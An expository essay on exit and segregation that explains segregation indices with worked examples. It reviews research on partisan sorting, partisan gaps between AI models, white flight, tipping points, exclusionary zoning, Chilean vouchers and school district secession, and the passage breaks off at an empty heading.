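A small model shows what must be true for Hirschman's failing school to lose its most demanding parents first, and with them much of its voice.

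Ten families use a public school of quality q. A private school of quality 10 charges a fee of 20. Let θ be the weight a family puts on quality, running from 1 for the least concerned family to 10 for the most. A family leaves if the improvement is worth more to it than the fee, that is, if

θ × (10 − q) > 20.

When q is 8, nobody leaves. If q falls to 7.5, the families with weights of 9 and 10 leave. If each family puts pressure on the school in proportion to how much it cares, the total pressure falls from 55 to 36, so losing a fifth of the families removes about a third of the pressure. If officials act only when the pressure reaches 40, they do nothing, though they would have fixed the school had everyone been forced to stay. If quality then drops to 7, the families with weights of 7 and 8 leave, and the pressure falls to 21.

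The argument assumes that officials respond to complaints and don't mind losing pupils. If the school loses money when a pupil leaves, the first departures may alarm officials more than complaints would, and exit could improve the school. The argument also assumes that the families who care most can pay to leave. Bénabou quotes the economist William Baumol, who wrote that those who leave declining cities are usually "the very persons who care and can afford to care". Many parents care just as much but can't afford to go. Where leaving depends on money, the school keeps some of its most determined critics, although officials may find poorer parents easier to ignore.

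### Mechanisms and magnitudes

Schelling's checkerboard model shows that individual moves can sharply divide a city even when its residents don't want to live apart, but it does not measure how much separation in a real city came about that way. He left out organized discrimination and the separation of rich from poor, and suggested that his own subject might rank third in importance behind them. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an online note that praises the model's beauty, goes further and says that it has "absolutely nothing to do with origins of racial segregation" as Americans practiced it. Even if that is right about the origins, individual moves could still help keep a city divided after the law has changed, as they do in Bénabou's account.

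Calibration brings a model closer to a real city, but its results still depend on the parameters and on what the modeler left out. Simple comparisons between cities are also inconclusive. Bénabou reports that, among 14 American metropolitan areas, those with smaller income gaps between city and suburbs had faster job growth, with a correlation of 0.91. That figure uses the income gaps of 1989, after the growth, and the correlation falls to 0.45 with the gaps of 1970, before the growth. He warns that neither figure shows whether separation slowed growth.

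## How segregation and isolation are measured

Schelling measured separation on his checkerboard by counting how many of each person's neighbors belonged to the same group. Researchers who study real towns, schools and news audiences have many other measures, and the choice among them can make the same split look large or small. *The dimensions of residential segregation* (Massey and Denton, 1988) surveyed 20 indices and sorted them by what they describe. Some describe a group's position on a map, such as how close it lives to the city center, and have no obvious use for a website. Indices of evenness (how similarly two groups are spread across places) and exposure (how likely their members are to meet) work for anything people can choose between.

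Suppose two news sites, the Herald and the Courier, serve 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans between them. The Herald has 60 Democratic and 40 Republican readers, and the Courier has 40 Democratic and 60 Republican readers.

### Dissimilarity

The most common measure of evenness is the dissimilarity index. For each place, take the share of all Democrats who are there and subtract the share of all Republicans who are there. Then add up the differences, ignoring minus signs, and halve the total:

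dissimilarity = ½ × Σ |d/D − r/R|

Here d and r are the numbers of Democrats and Republicans in one place, D and R are their totals, and Σ means a sum over all places. For the two news sites, the index is ½ × (|0.60 − 0.40| + |0.40 − 0.60|), or 0.20. The index is 0 when both groups are distributed across places in the same proportions and 1 when no place contains members of both.

Roberto (2015), in *The Divergence Index*, attributes part of the dissimilarity index's appeal to its simple meaning. It is the proportion of one group that would have to move for both groups to be distributed in the same way. In the example, 20 of the 100 Democrats would have to switch from the Herald to the Courier, leaving 40 readers from each party at the Herald and 60 at the Courier.

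A high dissimilarity score does not always mean that the groups are isolated from each other. Suppose 1,000 Democrats divide evenly between the two sites, and the only 20 Republicans all read the Courier. Dissimilarity is 0.50, because ten of the Republicans would have to switch sites to match the Democrats' even split. Yet the Republicans share the Courier with an audience that is 96 percent Democratic.

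### Exposure and isolation

A group's exposure to another group is the average share of that other group in the places its members use. Its isolation is the average share of its own members there:

isolation of Democrats = Σ (d/D) × (d/t)

where t is the total number of people in a place. In the example, 60 percent of Democrats read a site that is 60 percent Democratic, and 40 percent read one that is 40 percent Democratic. Their isolation is therefore 0.36 + 0.16, or 0.52, and their exposure to Republicans is 0.48.

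The Census Bureau's *Housing Patterns* warns that exposure and isolation depend on the relative sizes of the groups, while measures of evenness do not. If 90 percent of a town's residents are Democrats and every street has the same mix, dissimilarity, a measure of evenness, is 0, but the isolation index for Democrats is 0.90 even though nobody has sorted.

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline*, use a measure that allows for group size. They define a person's conservative exposure as the average share of conservatives in the audiences of the outlets that person visits. Their isolation index is a difference:

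isolation index = average conservative exposure of conservatives − average conservative exposure of liberals

The index for the two news sites is 0.52 − 0.48, or 0.04, when Democrats take the place of conservatives and Republicans take the place of liberals. So "isolation" can refer to either 0.52 or 0.04 in the same data. Below, "isolation" means the simple average and "isolation index" means the difference.

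A critic of exit could correctly report that a fifth of Democrats would have to change sites to even out the audiences, while a defender could correctly report that the average Democrat's audience is only four percentage points more Democratic than the average Republican's. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that their index also measures how much the division of readers among sites reduces chance encounters across party lines. If each reader met a random reader of the same site, 48 percent of meetings would cross party lines, which is 4 percent fewer than the 50 percent expected if everyone read a single site.

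When the two parties are the same size and the two sites have equal audiences, the isolation index is the square of the dissimilarity index. A slight split therefore scores much lower on isolation than on dissimilarity, but the two measures agree when separation is complete.

### The entropy index and its parts

The entropy index compares how mixed each place is with how mixed the whole population is. Entropy is a measure of variety:

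E = Σ p × log₂(1/p)

where p is each group's share. With two groups, E is 1 for an even mix and 0 if everyone belongs to the same group. Each news site has an entropy of 0.971, and the whole readership has an entropy of 1. The entropy index, usually written H, is

H = 1 − (average entropy of the places ÷ entropy of the whole population)

with larger places counting for more in the average. For the two sites H is 0.029, lower even than the isolation index. The table shows how the measures change as the sites' audiences move apart.

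| Larger and smaller party at each site | Dissimilarity | Isolation | Isolation index | Entropy index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 100% and 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

H is harder to interpret than dissimilarity, but unlike dissimilarity, it can be split into parts. For schools, total H equals the H between districts plus a weighted sum of the H within each district. Each district's weight is its share of all pupils times its entropy, divided by the entropy of the whole population.

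*A walkthrough of the segregation package*, a guide to statistical software, applies this to the race of pupils at 2,045 schools in 429 districts across three American states. Total H is 0.419, of which 0.098 comes from differences between states, 0.235 from differences between districts in the same state, and 0.086 from differences between schools in the same district. More than half of the segregation is between districts, and no single school board can reduce that part by reassigning pupils.

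The split shows where segregation occurs but not what caused it. If a state merged all its districts and every child stayed in their current school, the between-district part would become within-district segregation, and total H would not change.

Roberto objects that H measures relative diversity rather than segregation. At a university where 75 percent of students are women, suppose that 75 percent of engineering students are men. The engineering program has the same entropy as the university, so its own score on H is 0, although men are heavily overrepresented there. Roberto's alternative, the Divergence Index, compares each group's share in a place (p) with its share in the whole population (q):

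divergence = Σ p × log₂(p/q)

This gives the engineering program a score of 0.79. The objection matters most for the scores of single schools or neighborhoods. For a whole city or school system, H is the average divergence of all the places divided by the overall entropy, so both methods give 0.029 for the two news sites.

### Measuring each voter's neighbors

An index for census tracts gives everyone in a tract the same surroundings, even if they live at opposite ends of it. Brown and Enos (2021), in *Supplemental Information for The Measurement of Partisan Sorting for 180 Million Voters*, compute a separate figure for each registered voter in the United States. They find the voter's 1,000 nearest registered neighbors and give closer ones more weight:

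isolation of a voter = Σ (w × p) ÷ Σ w

Here p is the probability that a neighbor belongs to the voter's own party, and w is 1 divided by the distance to that neighbor. If p is instead the probability that the neighbor belongs to the other party, the result is the voter's exposure to that party.

Suppose a Democratic voter has only three neighbors: a Democrat 10 meters away and Republicans 20 and 50 meters away. The voter's isolation is 0.33 if all neighbors count equally, 0.59 if each is weighted by 1 divided by distance, and 0.78 if each is weighted by 1 divided by the square of the distance, as in one of Brown and Enos's checks. Voter files can't show which weighting best reflects how much neighbors see of each other.

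Brown and Enos used 1,000 neighbors for each voter because counting more, up to 50,000, made little difference in a sample of 10,000 voters. They count household members as neighbors, so a voter's isolation partly reflects whom they live with. Leaving out household members reduced but did not eliminate the differences between Democrats and Republicans in the same area.

Brown, Ventura and colleagues (2025), in *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation*, use an unweighted version, the share of the 1,000 neighbors who belong to the voter's party. They compare it with the share of the Twitter accounts a voter follows that belong to the voter's party, assuming that the two shares are on the same scale. But they measure party differently in each case. They infer a Twitter account's party from the politicians it follows and count accounts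 with middling scores as nonpartisan, whereas they give each neighbor without a party registration a probability of belonging to each party. A share of 0.60 may therefore mean something different on Twitter than among neighbors.

### Where the numbers can mislead

**The size of the unit.** A large unit can hide separation inside it. If one company owns the Herald and the Courier, counting readers by company instead of by newspaper lowers dissimilarity from 0.20 to 0. Brown and Enos found that, compared with their own measure, measures for tracts, ZIP codes, cities and voting precincts understated isolation on average but overstated it for many voters.

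Small samples can inflate measures of segregation. Suppose every block in a town has an even mix of rich and poor families, and a survey reaches two families on each block. By chance, about a quarter of the blocks will appear entirely rich and a quarter entirely poor. Dissimilarity and the isolation index will both be about 0.50, even though the town has no segregation.

The isolation index has this error because it counts each family as part of its own surroundings. Gentzkow and Shapiro avoid it by leaving each person out when they calculate that person's exposure. In the example, the other family on the block is equally likely to be rich or poor, so the corrected index is 0. Estimates of income segregation can have the same error when they come from surveys that sample few families per neighborhood. If a later survey has a smaller sample, income segregation may appear to rise even though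 nobody has moved. The error hardly matters in the school data, which cover about 878,000 pupils. Assigning them to schools at random would produce an H of about 0.005, compared with the actual 0.419.

**Registration and votes.** Only 30 states and Washington, D.C., record a voter's party. For other voters, Brown and Enos use the last party primary in which the person voted or, failing that, a probability based on age, race, gender, turnout and the precinct's 2016 vote. They checked these probabilities against a survey and found an average squared error of 0.23, which they interpret as about 77 percent accuracy. This interpretation is generous, since guessing 50 percent for everyone would give an error of 0.25. Their county averages match past presidential votes much better, with a correlation of 0.92, partly because the estimates use the 2016 vote.

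Researchers who use vote totals don't have to guess anyone's party, but they can't reliably tell who has left. If every Republican in a precinct stopped voting, the results would look the same as if they had all moved away.

People also meet outside their neighborhoods, at work, in shops and at school. Brown and colleagues asked 2,270 people about the politics of their neighbors, friends and coworkers, and found that people with like-minded neighbors tended to have like-minded friends and coworkers. This supports using neighbors as a stand-in for other contacts, although each person estimated the politics of all three groups and may have assumed they were alike.

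*Human mobility patterns are associated with experienced partisan segregation* (2023) uses phone data on visits to more than 4 million places to measure how much time people from each party spend there. The data show each visitor's home area but not their party, so the study infers party from the area's registered voters. If a bar attracted only the Republicans from a mixed area, the study would still count its customers as mixed.

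*Physical partisan proximity outweighs online ties in predicting US voting outcomes* (2025) subtracts a county's exposure to Democrats from its exposure to Republicans, giving a score between −1 and 1. The score shows whether people mostly encounter Republicans or Democrats, but it can hide a divided population. In the news example, the Herald would score −0.20 and the Courier 0.20, for an average of 0.

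Gentzkow and Shapiro measure which outlets people visit, not which articles they read. Suppose every Democrat at the Herald and the Courier reads one columnist and every Republican reads another. H is then 0.029 when calculated by site but 1 when calculated by columnist. In *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News*, Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016) use software to separate factual reporting from opinion pieces. But they still score each outlet by the conservative share of its audience, which is only a rough guide to the slant of any one article.

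The result also depends on how researchers measure site use. When Gentzkow and Shapiro gave each internet user equal weight and counted daily visits, they estimated an isolation index of 5.3 percentage points for online news. Counting monthly visits reduced it to 3.2, and counting minutes raised it to 10.8. In their main estimate, which weights people by how many visits they make, the index could range from 5.0 to 9.1 depending on how they treated people who call themselves "middle of the road."

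### Measures for AI models

The partisan gap in model choice is the difference between the percentages of Democrats and Republicans who choose a given AI model. If the Herald and the Courier were AI models, the gap would be 20 points, equivalent to the dissimilarity of 0.20. In the model-choice experiment that Törnberg and colleagues draw on, the gap was 10.3 points in an initial task and 19.9 points in a later one that rewarded accuracy. With only two equally popular models and parties of equal size, these gaps would correspond to isolation indices of about 0.01 and 0.04. The gap does not show how much politics matters to users because, as Törnberg and colleagues point out, it could come from a strong response to a small political difference between models or a weak response to a large one.

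Choice divergence measures how differently two models behave. It is the share of questions on which they choose different answers. It has no political direction, so researchers also calculate the directional political gap. For each answer a, let

m(a) = s_D(a) − s_R(a)

where s_D(a) and s_R(a) are the shares of Democrats and Republicans who gave that answer in a survey. The directional gap is the average, over all questions, of m for the answer chosen by the model trained on mostly Democratic feedback minus m for the answer chosen by the model trained on mostly Republican feedback.

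Suppose 70 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans favor a policy, and everyone else opposes it. Then m is 0.30 for "favor" and −0.30 for "oppose". If the Democratic-trained model answers "favor" and the other answers "oppose", the difference is 0.60. Now suppose ten questions have these percentages and the models disagree on four. On three of those, the models answer as above, and on the fourth their answers are reversed. Choice divergence is 0.40, but the directional gap is (3 × 0.60 − 0.60) ÷ 10, or 0.12.

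Two copies of a model can diverge by chance during training, even if they learn from the same people. Törnberg and colleagues did not train pairs on identical mixes of feedback, so they can't say how much of the divergence was due to chance. The directional gap is more informative on this point because chance alone should favor neither party. They tested the models on the 160 test questions that most divided the parties, so their figures don't describe ordinary use.

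These measures also don't cover private conversations, in which a model may adapt to the person using it. If all 200 readers in the example switched to a single AI model that told Democrats one thing and Republicans another, the partisan gap in model choice would be 0. Törnberg and colleagues tested for such tailoring by telling a model the user's party and checking whether its answers changed. In everyday use, a model might infer a person's politics from earlier conversations, which outside researchers can rarely see.

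The questions are also multiple-choice items from opinion surveys, so the answers don't show whether people who use different models agree on the facts. Two models could recommend opposite policies while citing the same crime figures. Measures of news audiences have the same limitation. Gentzkow and Shapiro note that conservatives and liberals often disagree about important facts even though most of them get their news from the same sources. To measure epistemic fragmentation, researchers would have to ask people the same factual questions before and after they used different models.

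## Historical and statistical evidence on white flight and municipal fragmentation

A segregation index measures how far apart two groups live but not why. In 1980, 72 percent of Black Americans in metropolitan areas lived in central cities, compared with 33 percent of white Americans. That gap had widened between 1940 and 1970 as four million Black migrants left the South, mostly for city neighborhoods, and white families left the cities for the suburbs. "White flight" refers only to the white departures made in response to Black arrivals.

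Most white families had reasons besides race to move to the suburbs. The economic historian Leah Boustan (2014) attributes the growth of white suburbs mainly to rising incomes and new highways. To measure white flight, researchers have to estimate how many more white residents left than would have left anyway.

### Counting departures per arrival

In the 1950s, northern and western cities lost about two white residents for each Black resident they gained. This doesn't prove that the arrivals caused the departures. A new highway might have drawn white residents out of a city, and the cheaper housing they left behind might then have attracted Black migrants. Factory jobs might have attracted migrants and also paid white workers enough to buy houses in the suburbs.

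Boustan (2010), in *Was Postwar Suburbanization “White Flight”?*, avoided this problem by using migration that began with changes in the South. She predicted how many Black residents would leave each southern county from conditions such as the share of its land planted in cotton, because machines were replacing cotton workers. In the 1940s, for every ten percentage points more land in cotton, about six more people left per 100 Black residents. She then totaled the predictions for each state and divided its migrants among northern cities in the same proportions as people who had left that state between 1935 and 1940. Those proportions partly reflected old railroad routes. Migrants from Mississippi went mostly to Chicago and St. Louis, while the largest share of those from neighboring Alabama went to Detroit.

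The predicted number of arrivals in Detroit therefore depends on southern farming and earlier settlement, not on what was happening in Detroit at the time. Using these predictions, Boustan estimates that each Black arrival led to 2.7 white departures. The median city had 200,000 white residents and received 19,000 Black migrants over the period, so about 52,000 whites left in response. On balance the city lost 17 percent of its population, about as much as other research attributes to one new interstate highway through a city.

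Some whites would have left even if they had been indifferent to race, because newcomers push up the price of housing. If price were the only reason, one white resident would leave for each arrival, which would return prices to their old level. The estimate of 2.7 departures per arrival is too high for price to be the whole explanation. House prices also fell in shrinking cities as the Black share of the population rose, which suggests that fewer people wanted to live there. In growing cities, prices held steady but builders put up fewer homes.

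Boustan's method would fail if the migrants of the late 1930s had chosen cities that were going to lose white residents later for other reasons. She checked this by starting the count in 1950, which leaves a gap of ten years, and got a similar estimate of 3.0. The larger doubt is why white residents left. Most of the migrants were both Black and poor, so Boustan can't tell whether white residents objected to their race or their poverty. She also can't tell whether white residents were leaving a neighborhood or a city government. Many lived in all-white areas far from any Black neighborhood, and may have left over taxes, city spending or, in the 1960s, the desegregation of schools. Families who moved for those reasons were using exit much as Tiebout described.

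The loss of population did not last. Between 1940 and 2000, each Black arrival led to only about one non-Black departure, partly because immigrants later moved into the same cities. Boustan and Margo (2013) link white suburbanization to rising homeownership among Black residents of central cities.

### Flight before the suburbs

Black ghettos had formed in most northern cities by 1930, before the postwar suburbs opened and the federal government began insuring mortgages. Shertzer and Walsh (2018) studied this period in *The Origins of Urban Segregation in the United States* by digitizing maps of census districts in ten large cities. Like Boustan, they used differences in Black migration that were unrelated to conditions in the neighborhoods where migrants settled. White households left the neighborhoods that received Black migrants, and did so at an accelerating rate between 1900 and 1930.

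Shertzer and Walsh estimated the effect of white flight using a simple model in which Black families faced stronger or weaker barriers to entering new neighborhoods. They conclude that white flight explains as much as half of the rise in segregation during the 1920s, and that segregation would probably have arisen even without effective barriers. The figure of half is an upper estimate and depends on assumptions about where Black families would have lived if nobody had stopped them.

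Real estate agents also encouraged some of the flight for profit, through a practice called blockbusting. They bought a few houses near a Black neighborhood and rented them to Black families. When white neighbors panicked, the agents bought their houses cheaply and divided them into cramped apartments for more Black tenants. These sales appear in census data as white departures, but the sellers were hardly making a considered choice among communities.

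### Looking for the tipping point

Schelling's model predicts that white residents will leave quickly once the minority share of a neighborhood passes some threshold. In *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, Card, Mas and Rothstein (2008) looked for such thresholds in census tracts (areas of about 4,000 people) in more than 100 metropolitan areas between 1970 and 2000. They compared tracts just below a possible tipping point with tracts just above it. If whites respond smoothly to the minority share, the two sets of tracts should change similarly.

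A search for a city's tipping point can turn up a sudden drop in white population growth that is only chance, so Card and colleagues used two-thirds of each city's tracts to locate the point and the remaining third to measure the drop. The point averaged a minority share of about 12 percent in the 1970s and 14 percent in the 1990s, counting Hispanic residents as part of the minority. White population growth was 12 percentage points lower just above the point than just below it in the 1970s, 14 points lower in the 1980s and 7 points lower in the 1990s. In a tract of 4,000 people, a gap of 12 points means 480 fewer white residents after ten years than in a similar tract just below the point. Tipping points were higher in cities where white residents expressed more tolerant racial attitudes.

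In later work, Card and the same co-authors found that neighborhoods below the threshold attracted both white and minority residents, so some could stay mixed. This is more hopeful than Schelling's simplest case, in which a mixed neighborhood would always tip one way or the other.

The drop may also have occurred because whites moving into new suburbs avoided the more mixed ones, which would reduce white growth at the threshold even if no white resident left. Davis, Easton and Thies (2025), in *Segregation, Spillovers, and the Locus of Racial Change*, tested this by analyzing three kinds of tract separately. In the suburbs, the large drops of the 1970s and 1980s came from white families moving to areas far from minority neighborhoods. In city tracts far from those neighborhoods, where Schelling's single-neighborhood model should work best, there was no measurable tipping in those two decades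 and only a little in the 1990s. Tracts close to minority neighborhoods did tip, but the drop averaged only about 5 percent.

In the 1970s, those nearby tracts were more than six times as likely as suburban tracts to have white losses of 25 percentage points or more, yet the measured tipping effect there was half as large. The size of the tipping effect is therefore a poor guide to where flight happened. Card and colleagues' own results fit this reading. Just above the tipping point, new construction fell sharply and minority arrivals hardly rose, as one would expect if white buyers were choosing to build elsewhere.

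Few neighborhoods were mixed enough to tip, so tipping also explains little of the flight that Boustan measured. She sets aside one departure per arrival as a possible response to prices, and calculates that neighborhoods in the tipping range could account for at most 20 percent of the remaining departures.

Blair (2023), in *Beyond Racial Attitudes*, estimated tipping points for 38,000 tracts between 1970 and 2010. At first, differences in tipping points between metropolitan areas were more closely related to racial attitudes than to the alternatives open to households, but over time this reversed. How readily people leave a neighborhood depends on where else they can go, and local governments have a good deal of control over that.

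### Law, force and price

Whites who left could usually choose where to go, but Black families often could not follow them. Early in the twentieth century, white residents kept neighborhoods segregated through private understandings and vigilante violence. When these methods began to fail, they lobbied city governments for racial zoning. Between 1910 and 1917, several cities passed laws that barred members of a block's racial majority from selling or renting to members of another race. The Supreme Court struck down racial zoning in *Buchanan v. Warley* (1917).

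Segregation then relied heavily on two other methods, restrictive covenants and ordinary zoning. Covenants were clauses in property deeds that forbade sale to Black buyers, while zoning could discriminate without mentioning race. Shertzer and Walsh describe research on Chicago's first zoning ordinance, adopted in 1923. The research used a 1922 survey of every block to account for existing land use, and showed that the city was more likely to zone Black neighborhoods for industry and crowded housing than it was to zone neighborhoods of native-born whites that way.

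Federal officials began redlining in the 1930s, marking neighborhoods as poor risks for mortgages, often because Black families lived there. Redlining came too late to have created the ghettos of the 1920s, but Shertzer and Walsh cite evidence that a bad rating lowered a neighborhood's homeownership and credit scores for decades.

House prices offer a way to tell organized exclusion from individual choice. If whites act together to keep Black families out, those families must compete for homes in a few permitted areas and will pay more than whites for similar housing. If whites simply prefer white neighbors, they will pay extra to live near them. In *The Rise and Decline of the American Ghetto*, Cutler, Glaeser and Vigdor (1999) found that Black families paid more for similar housing in the middle of the century, but that by 1990 whites were paying extra to live near other whites. They concluded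 that "decentralized racism" had replaced the legal barriers. An NBER summary of an earlier version of the research, published under the same title, adds that covenants were much more common in the more segregated cities. It also reports that Black renters still paid relatively more in those cities, so the older pattern had not disappeared.

But a price gap can't show what whites were paying for. Houses in white suburbs often came with better schools and lower taxes, so buyers who cared only about those would also have paid more. Zoning could also keep prices high by limiting the number of homes.

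In *Segregation by Design*, the political scientist Jessica Trounstine argues that local government was central to segregation, and that neither racial hostility nor differences in income are enough to create and maintain it. A homeowner acting alone can't protect a neighborhood's property values or schools, because any neighbor may sell to an outsider or an apartment builder. Local governments solved this problem for white homeowners by deciding what could be built and where.

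In *Racial Residential Segregation in American Cities*, Boustan considers Black families' own preferences, organized exclusion and individual white departures as causes of segregation, and judges the departures most important. Her view can be reconciled with Trounstine's, because white families could leave a mixed neighborhood without help from the law but relied on covenants and zoning to keep Black families from following them. The figure of 2.7 white departures per Black arrival therefore measures exit when white families could move far more freely than Black families. It doesn't show how many white families would have left if every suburb had been open to Black buyers, and some might have seen little point in going.

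### Camden and Cherry Hill

Trounstine's main example is a pair of New Jersey towns. In 1930 Camden was a busy city of 118,000 people, and its government spent nearly $950 per resident in 2012 dollars, well above the national median. Cherry Hill was a farming community that went bankrupt in the Depression and still had fewer than 6,000 residents in 1940.

Camden adopted zoning in 1928 and built separate public housing for white and Black tenants ten years later. In 1944, no Black child attended a white elementary school there, although state law had forbidden school segregation since 1881. When the NAACP sued the school district, officials replied that Black parents had never asked for places. The NAACP ran newspaper advertisements urging Black parents to ask, and in 1947 hundreds of Black children enrolled in schools that had been all white.

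This was a success for voice, but many white families then exited. In the 30 years after the Second World War, Cherry Hill's population grew tenfold and Camden's fell by 13 percent. Federally insured mortgages and new highways made the move cheap. Cherry Hill's zoning effectively prohibited housing for people with low or moderate incomes.

By 2014, the median household income was $26,000 in Camden and $89,500 in Cherry Hill. Five percent of Camden's residents were white, compared with 75 percent of Cherry Hill's. Cherry Hill collected twice as much tax per person. Camden closed its main library in 2011, while Cherry Hill's had more than 400,000 items to lend.

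The boundary matters because each town pays for its own services. If Camden and Cherry Hill were one city, rich and poor might still live in different neighborhoods, but they would share a tax base and elect the same council. Once a suburb incorporates (forms its own municipal government), its residents can tax themselves for their own schools and roads and use zoning to limit who moves in. The Regulatory Review's *Land Use Regulation and Residential Segregation* lists the usual tools, including minimum lot sizes and limits on apartment buildings. Although none of them refers to race, they keep out poorer families, as Soon points out, and decades of discrimination had left many Black families poor.

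Courts have had limited success against such rules. In 1975, Black residents of nearby Mount Laurel and local NAACP chapters won a case against exclusionary zoning in New Jersey. The state then required Cherry Hill to zone for thousands of low-income homes. The town declined and was still in litigation over affordable housing 40 years later.

### *Milliken v. Bradley*

School district lines took on new legal importance in the 1970s. A federal judge found that officials had deliberately segregated Detroit's schools. Most of the city's pupils were Black by then, so moving them among city schools could do little to integrate classrooms, and the judge called for a plan that also covered 53 suburban districts.

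In *Milliken v. Bradley* (1974), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a court could not impose a desegregation remedy across school district lines unless a violation in one district had caused significant segregation in another, or officials had drawn the lines to separate the races. Plaintiffs have rarely been able to prove either, so the ruling largely confined desegregation orders to single districts.

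White parents in a city under such an order could now usually escape it by moving to a suburb, and stricter desegregation of the city's schools gave them more reason to leave. A community might also escape an order by forming its own district. After *Milliken*, federal courts could seldom remedy segregation between districts, which accounted for most of the segregation in the three-state school data described earlier.

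### Whether more governments mean more sorting

If Tiebout was right, people should sort themselves more finely where they have more local governments to choose from. Miguel Urquiola tested this for schools in *Does School Choice Lead to Sorting?* (2005). He compared metropolitan areas that have many school districts with those that have few. He also compared primary with secondary schooling within the same area, since some areas have more districts at one level than at the other. Where there were more districts, both districts and schools were more homogeneous, and fewer children attended private schools. The second result makes sense if families move to a suitable district instead of paying private school fees.

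The main doubt is that the number of districts may itself result from people's wish to live apart. Alberto Alesina, Reza Baqir and Caroline Hoxby examined this in *Political Jurisdictions in Heterogeneous Communities* (2004). A larger district or town can spread its costs over more people, but its residents are likely to disagree more. The paper found that Americans gave up some of the savings of larger jurisdictions to avoid racial diversity and, less clearly, to avoid mixing incomes. Differences in religion and ethnicity had little effect. To check whether diversity affected the number of jurisdictions or the reverse, the researchers used the two world wars, when demand for labor brought Black workers to some northern counties and not others. As Boustan notes, they also found that racially diverse areas merged fewer school districts, particularly in states where both districts had to agree.

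Causation therefore seems to run both ways. Diversity leads people to keep or create more boundaries, and those boundaries then make it easier for them to sort themselves. So comparing fragmented areas with consolidated ones will overstate how much sorting fragmentation itself causes.

How local governments use their powers matters, as well as how many governments there are. Trounstine argues in *The Geography of Inequality* that land use regulation produces segregation between cities along racial and class lines. If so, a region with ten towns that allow apartments could end up less segregated than a region with three towns that forbid them.

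### Cheaper exit in Chile

Families can also change schools without moving house if the government pays. In 1981, Chile began paying private schools a voucher for each pupil they enrolled, much as it funded public schools. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Miguel Urquiola report in *The Effects of Generalized School Choice on Achievement and Stratification* (2006) that more than 1,000 private schools opened as a result, and the share of pupils in private schools rose by about 20 percentage points.

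Hsieh and Urquiola compared about 150 municipalities where private enrollment had grown by very different amounts. Average test scores and years of schooling did not improve any faster where it grew more. Public schools did lose their better pupils to private ones, as Hirschman feared. But private schools did not open at random, and if they opened where public schools were already getting worse, the comparison would understate their benefits.

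Chile's private schools could also turn pupils away, and from the 1990s many charged fees on top of the voucher. Schools therefore did some of the sorting. A reform in 2008 raised the voucher for poor children and barred participating schools from charging them fees. Richard Murnane and colleagues (2017) found that scores rose over the next five years and that the gap between richer and poorer pupils shrank by about a third. In *Illusory Gains from Chile's Targeted School Voucher Experiment* (2019), Benjamin Feigenberg, Rui Yan and Steven Rivkin doubted that the reform caused much of this. In 2015 Chile began phasing out fees and most selection in schools that take public money.

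### Segregation today

Racial segregation in American neighborhoods has fallen since 1970. Manhattan Institute's *The End of the Segregated Century*, which used the 2010 census, found cities more integrated by the standard measure than at any time since 1910. John Logan and Brian Stults found that the average dissimilarity between Black and white residents of metropolitan areas fell further, from about 0.59 in 2010 to 0.55 in 2020. At that level, more than half of Black residents would still have to move to be spread across neighborhoods in the same way as whites. Davis and colleagues note that 15 of the 50 cities with the largest Black populations, including New York and Chicago, remain in the range that Massey and Denton classed as high segregation.

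Daniel Lichter, Domenico Parisi and Michael Taquino (2015) used the entropy index to split segregation in 222 metropolitan areas into a part within towns and a part between them. Total segregation fell from 1990 to 2010, but the part between towns grew. Evidence on white flight from the suburbs is mixed, according to Neubauer, although studies find that richer white suburban residents are more likely than poorer ones to move after Black families arrive.

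Income segregation, by contrast, has risen. Sean Reardon and Kendra Bischoff found that the share of families living in either poor or affluent neighborhoods rose from 15 percent in 1970 to 31 percent in 2007. Part of this increase reflects the growing gap between rich and poor, which would push more neighborhoods into the two categories even if nobody moved. In separate 2018 studies, Logan and Reardon showed that smaller census samples also made the rise after 2000 look larger than it was.

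## Case studies of school district secession

In a school district secession, a town or suburb withdraws from a larger district and sets up its own, taking its pupils and taxable property with it. Nobody has to move house, and the whole community leaves at once, including residents who voted to stay.

### How a community leaves

Alabama has one of the easiest procedures for secession. According to Brookings' *Do school secessions worsen racial segregation?*, a city there with more than 5,000 residents needs only the signatures of 15 percent of its eligible voters and a referendum. Other states also let people outside the seceding community vote. According to Sparks (2019), in *Wealthier Enclaves Breaking Away From School Districts*, Texas requires both the departing community and the rest of the district to vote in favor. In Louisiana the whole state votes, because a new district needs a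 constitutional amendment to get the same funding and taxing powers as the others.

The two districts must then divide what they owned together. A new district usually wants the school buildings inside its borders, although taxpayers across the old district paid for them. Pike Road, a town that left the Montgomery County district in Alabama in 2015, bought two buildings from the county, according to District Administration. K-12 Dive reports that a 2019 Alabama law makes any new district in Baldwin County pay for the buildings it takes and for related contracts. If the old district still owes money on a school, the two must also agree on who repays the debt.

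The tax base usually matters more than the buildings. Suppose Highfield, with 2,000 pupils and $1 million of taxable property per pupil, shares a district with Lowfield, which has 8,000 pupils and $300,000 per pupil. A 1 percent tax raises $4,400 per pupil across the district. If Highfield secedes, the same tax raises $10,000 per pupil in Highfield and $3,000 in Lowfield. State aid may make up some of the difference.

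About thirty states have a procedure for secession. Wilson (2017), in *The New School Segregation*, counts 21 that require a referendum, 21 that require a state agency's approval and three that require a constitutional amendment; some require more than one of these. Only six states consider the racial and socioeconomic effects of a secession, and only four consider the effect on the district left behind, according to EdBuild figures cited in the law review article *Opting Out*.

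### How many have left

EdBuild, a nonprofit that campaigned for fairer school funding, produced the most widely used counts of secessions. Its 2017 report found 71 attempts since 2000, of which 47 had succeeded. Two years later, EdBuild's Zahava Stadler reported 128 attempts and 74 successes in The Hechinger Report. Much of the increase came from a recount of earlier years, which raised the number of successes between 2000 and 2016 to 63. The other 11 came in the next two years. The rate rose from about four a year to five or six, but a single law can produce several secessions at once, as in the earlier period, when six Memphis suburbs left the same district together.

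EdBuild's count ends in 2019. In a 2022 report, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found 36 secessions in ten years of data, but those years overlap with EdBuild's, so the two totals can't be added. Two later attempts failed. California's state board of education rejected a proposed district in July 2022, as CSBA's *GAO reports detail array of issues related to COVID, segregation* notes, and Louisiana's voters rejected one for the city of St. George in May 2026.

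### Who tries to leave

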